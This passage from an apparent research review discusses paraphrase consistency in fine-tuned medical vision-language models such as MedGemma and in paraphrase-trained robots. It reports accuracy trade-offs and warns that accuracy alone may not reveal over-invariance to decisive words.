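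Fine-tuning made the smaller MedGemma more stable, with mixed effects on accuracy. With LoRA on all 34 layers, rewording changed 3.3% of answers about X-rays from a Boston hospital, down from 6.7% before fine-tuning, but accuracy on X-rays from a Spanish hospital fell from 59.0% to 40.0%. With LoRA on only five layers, rewording changed 4.2% of answers about the Boston X-rays, and accuracy on the Spanish ones rose to 82.1%. The published blank-image and swapped-image results don't cover these fine-tuned versions, so it's unclear whether either became stable by ignoring the image.

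Accuracy alone can rule out only the crudest over-invariance, in which a model gives every question the same answer. Training with the accuracy loss described earlier stopped the model in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* from doing this. The share of its answers that changed under rewording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%. But the model could still miss a single decisive word, and its accuracy might not reveal this because ordinary test questions rarely come in pairs that differ by one word.

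The robot experiments described earlier have the same gap. Giving the paraphrase-trained robot an instruction for a different task showed that it still used its instructions, but switching tasks is a much larger change than replacing "left" with "right".
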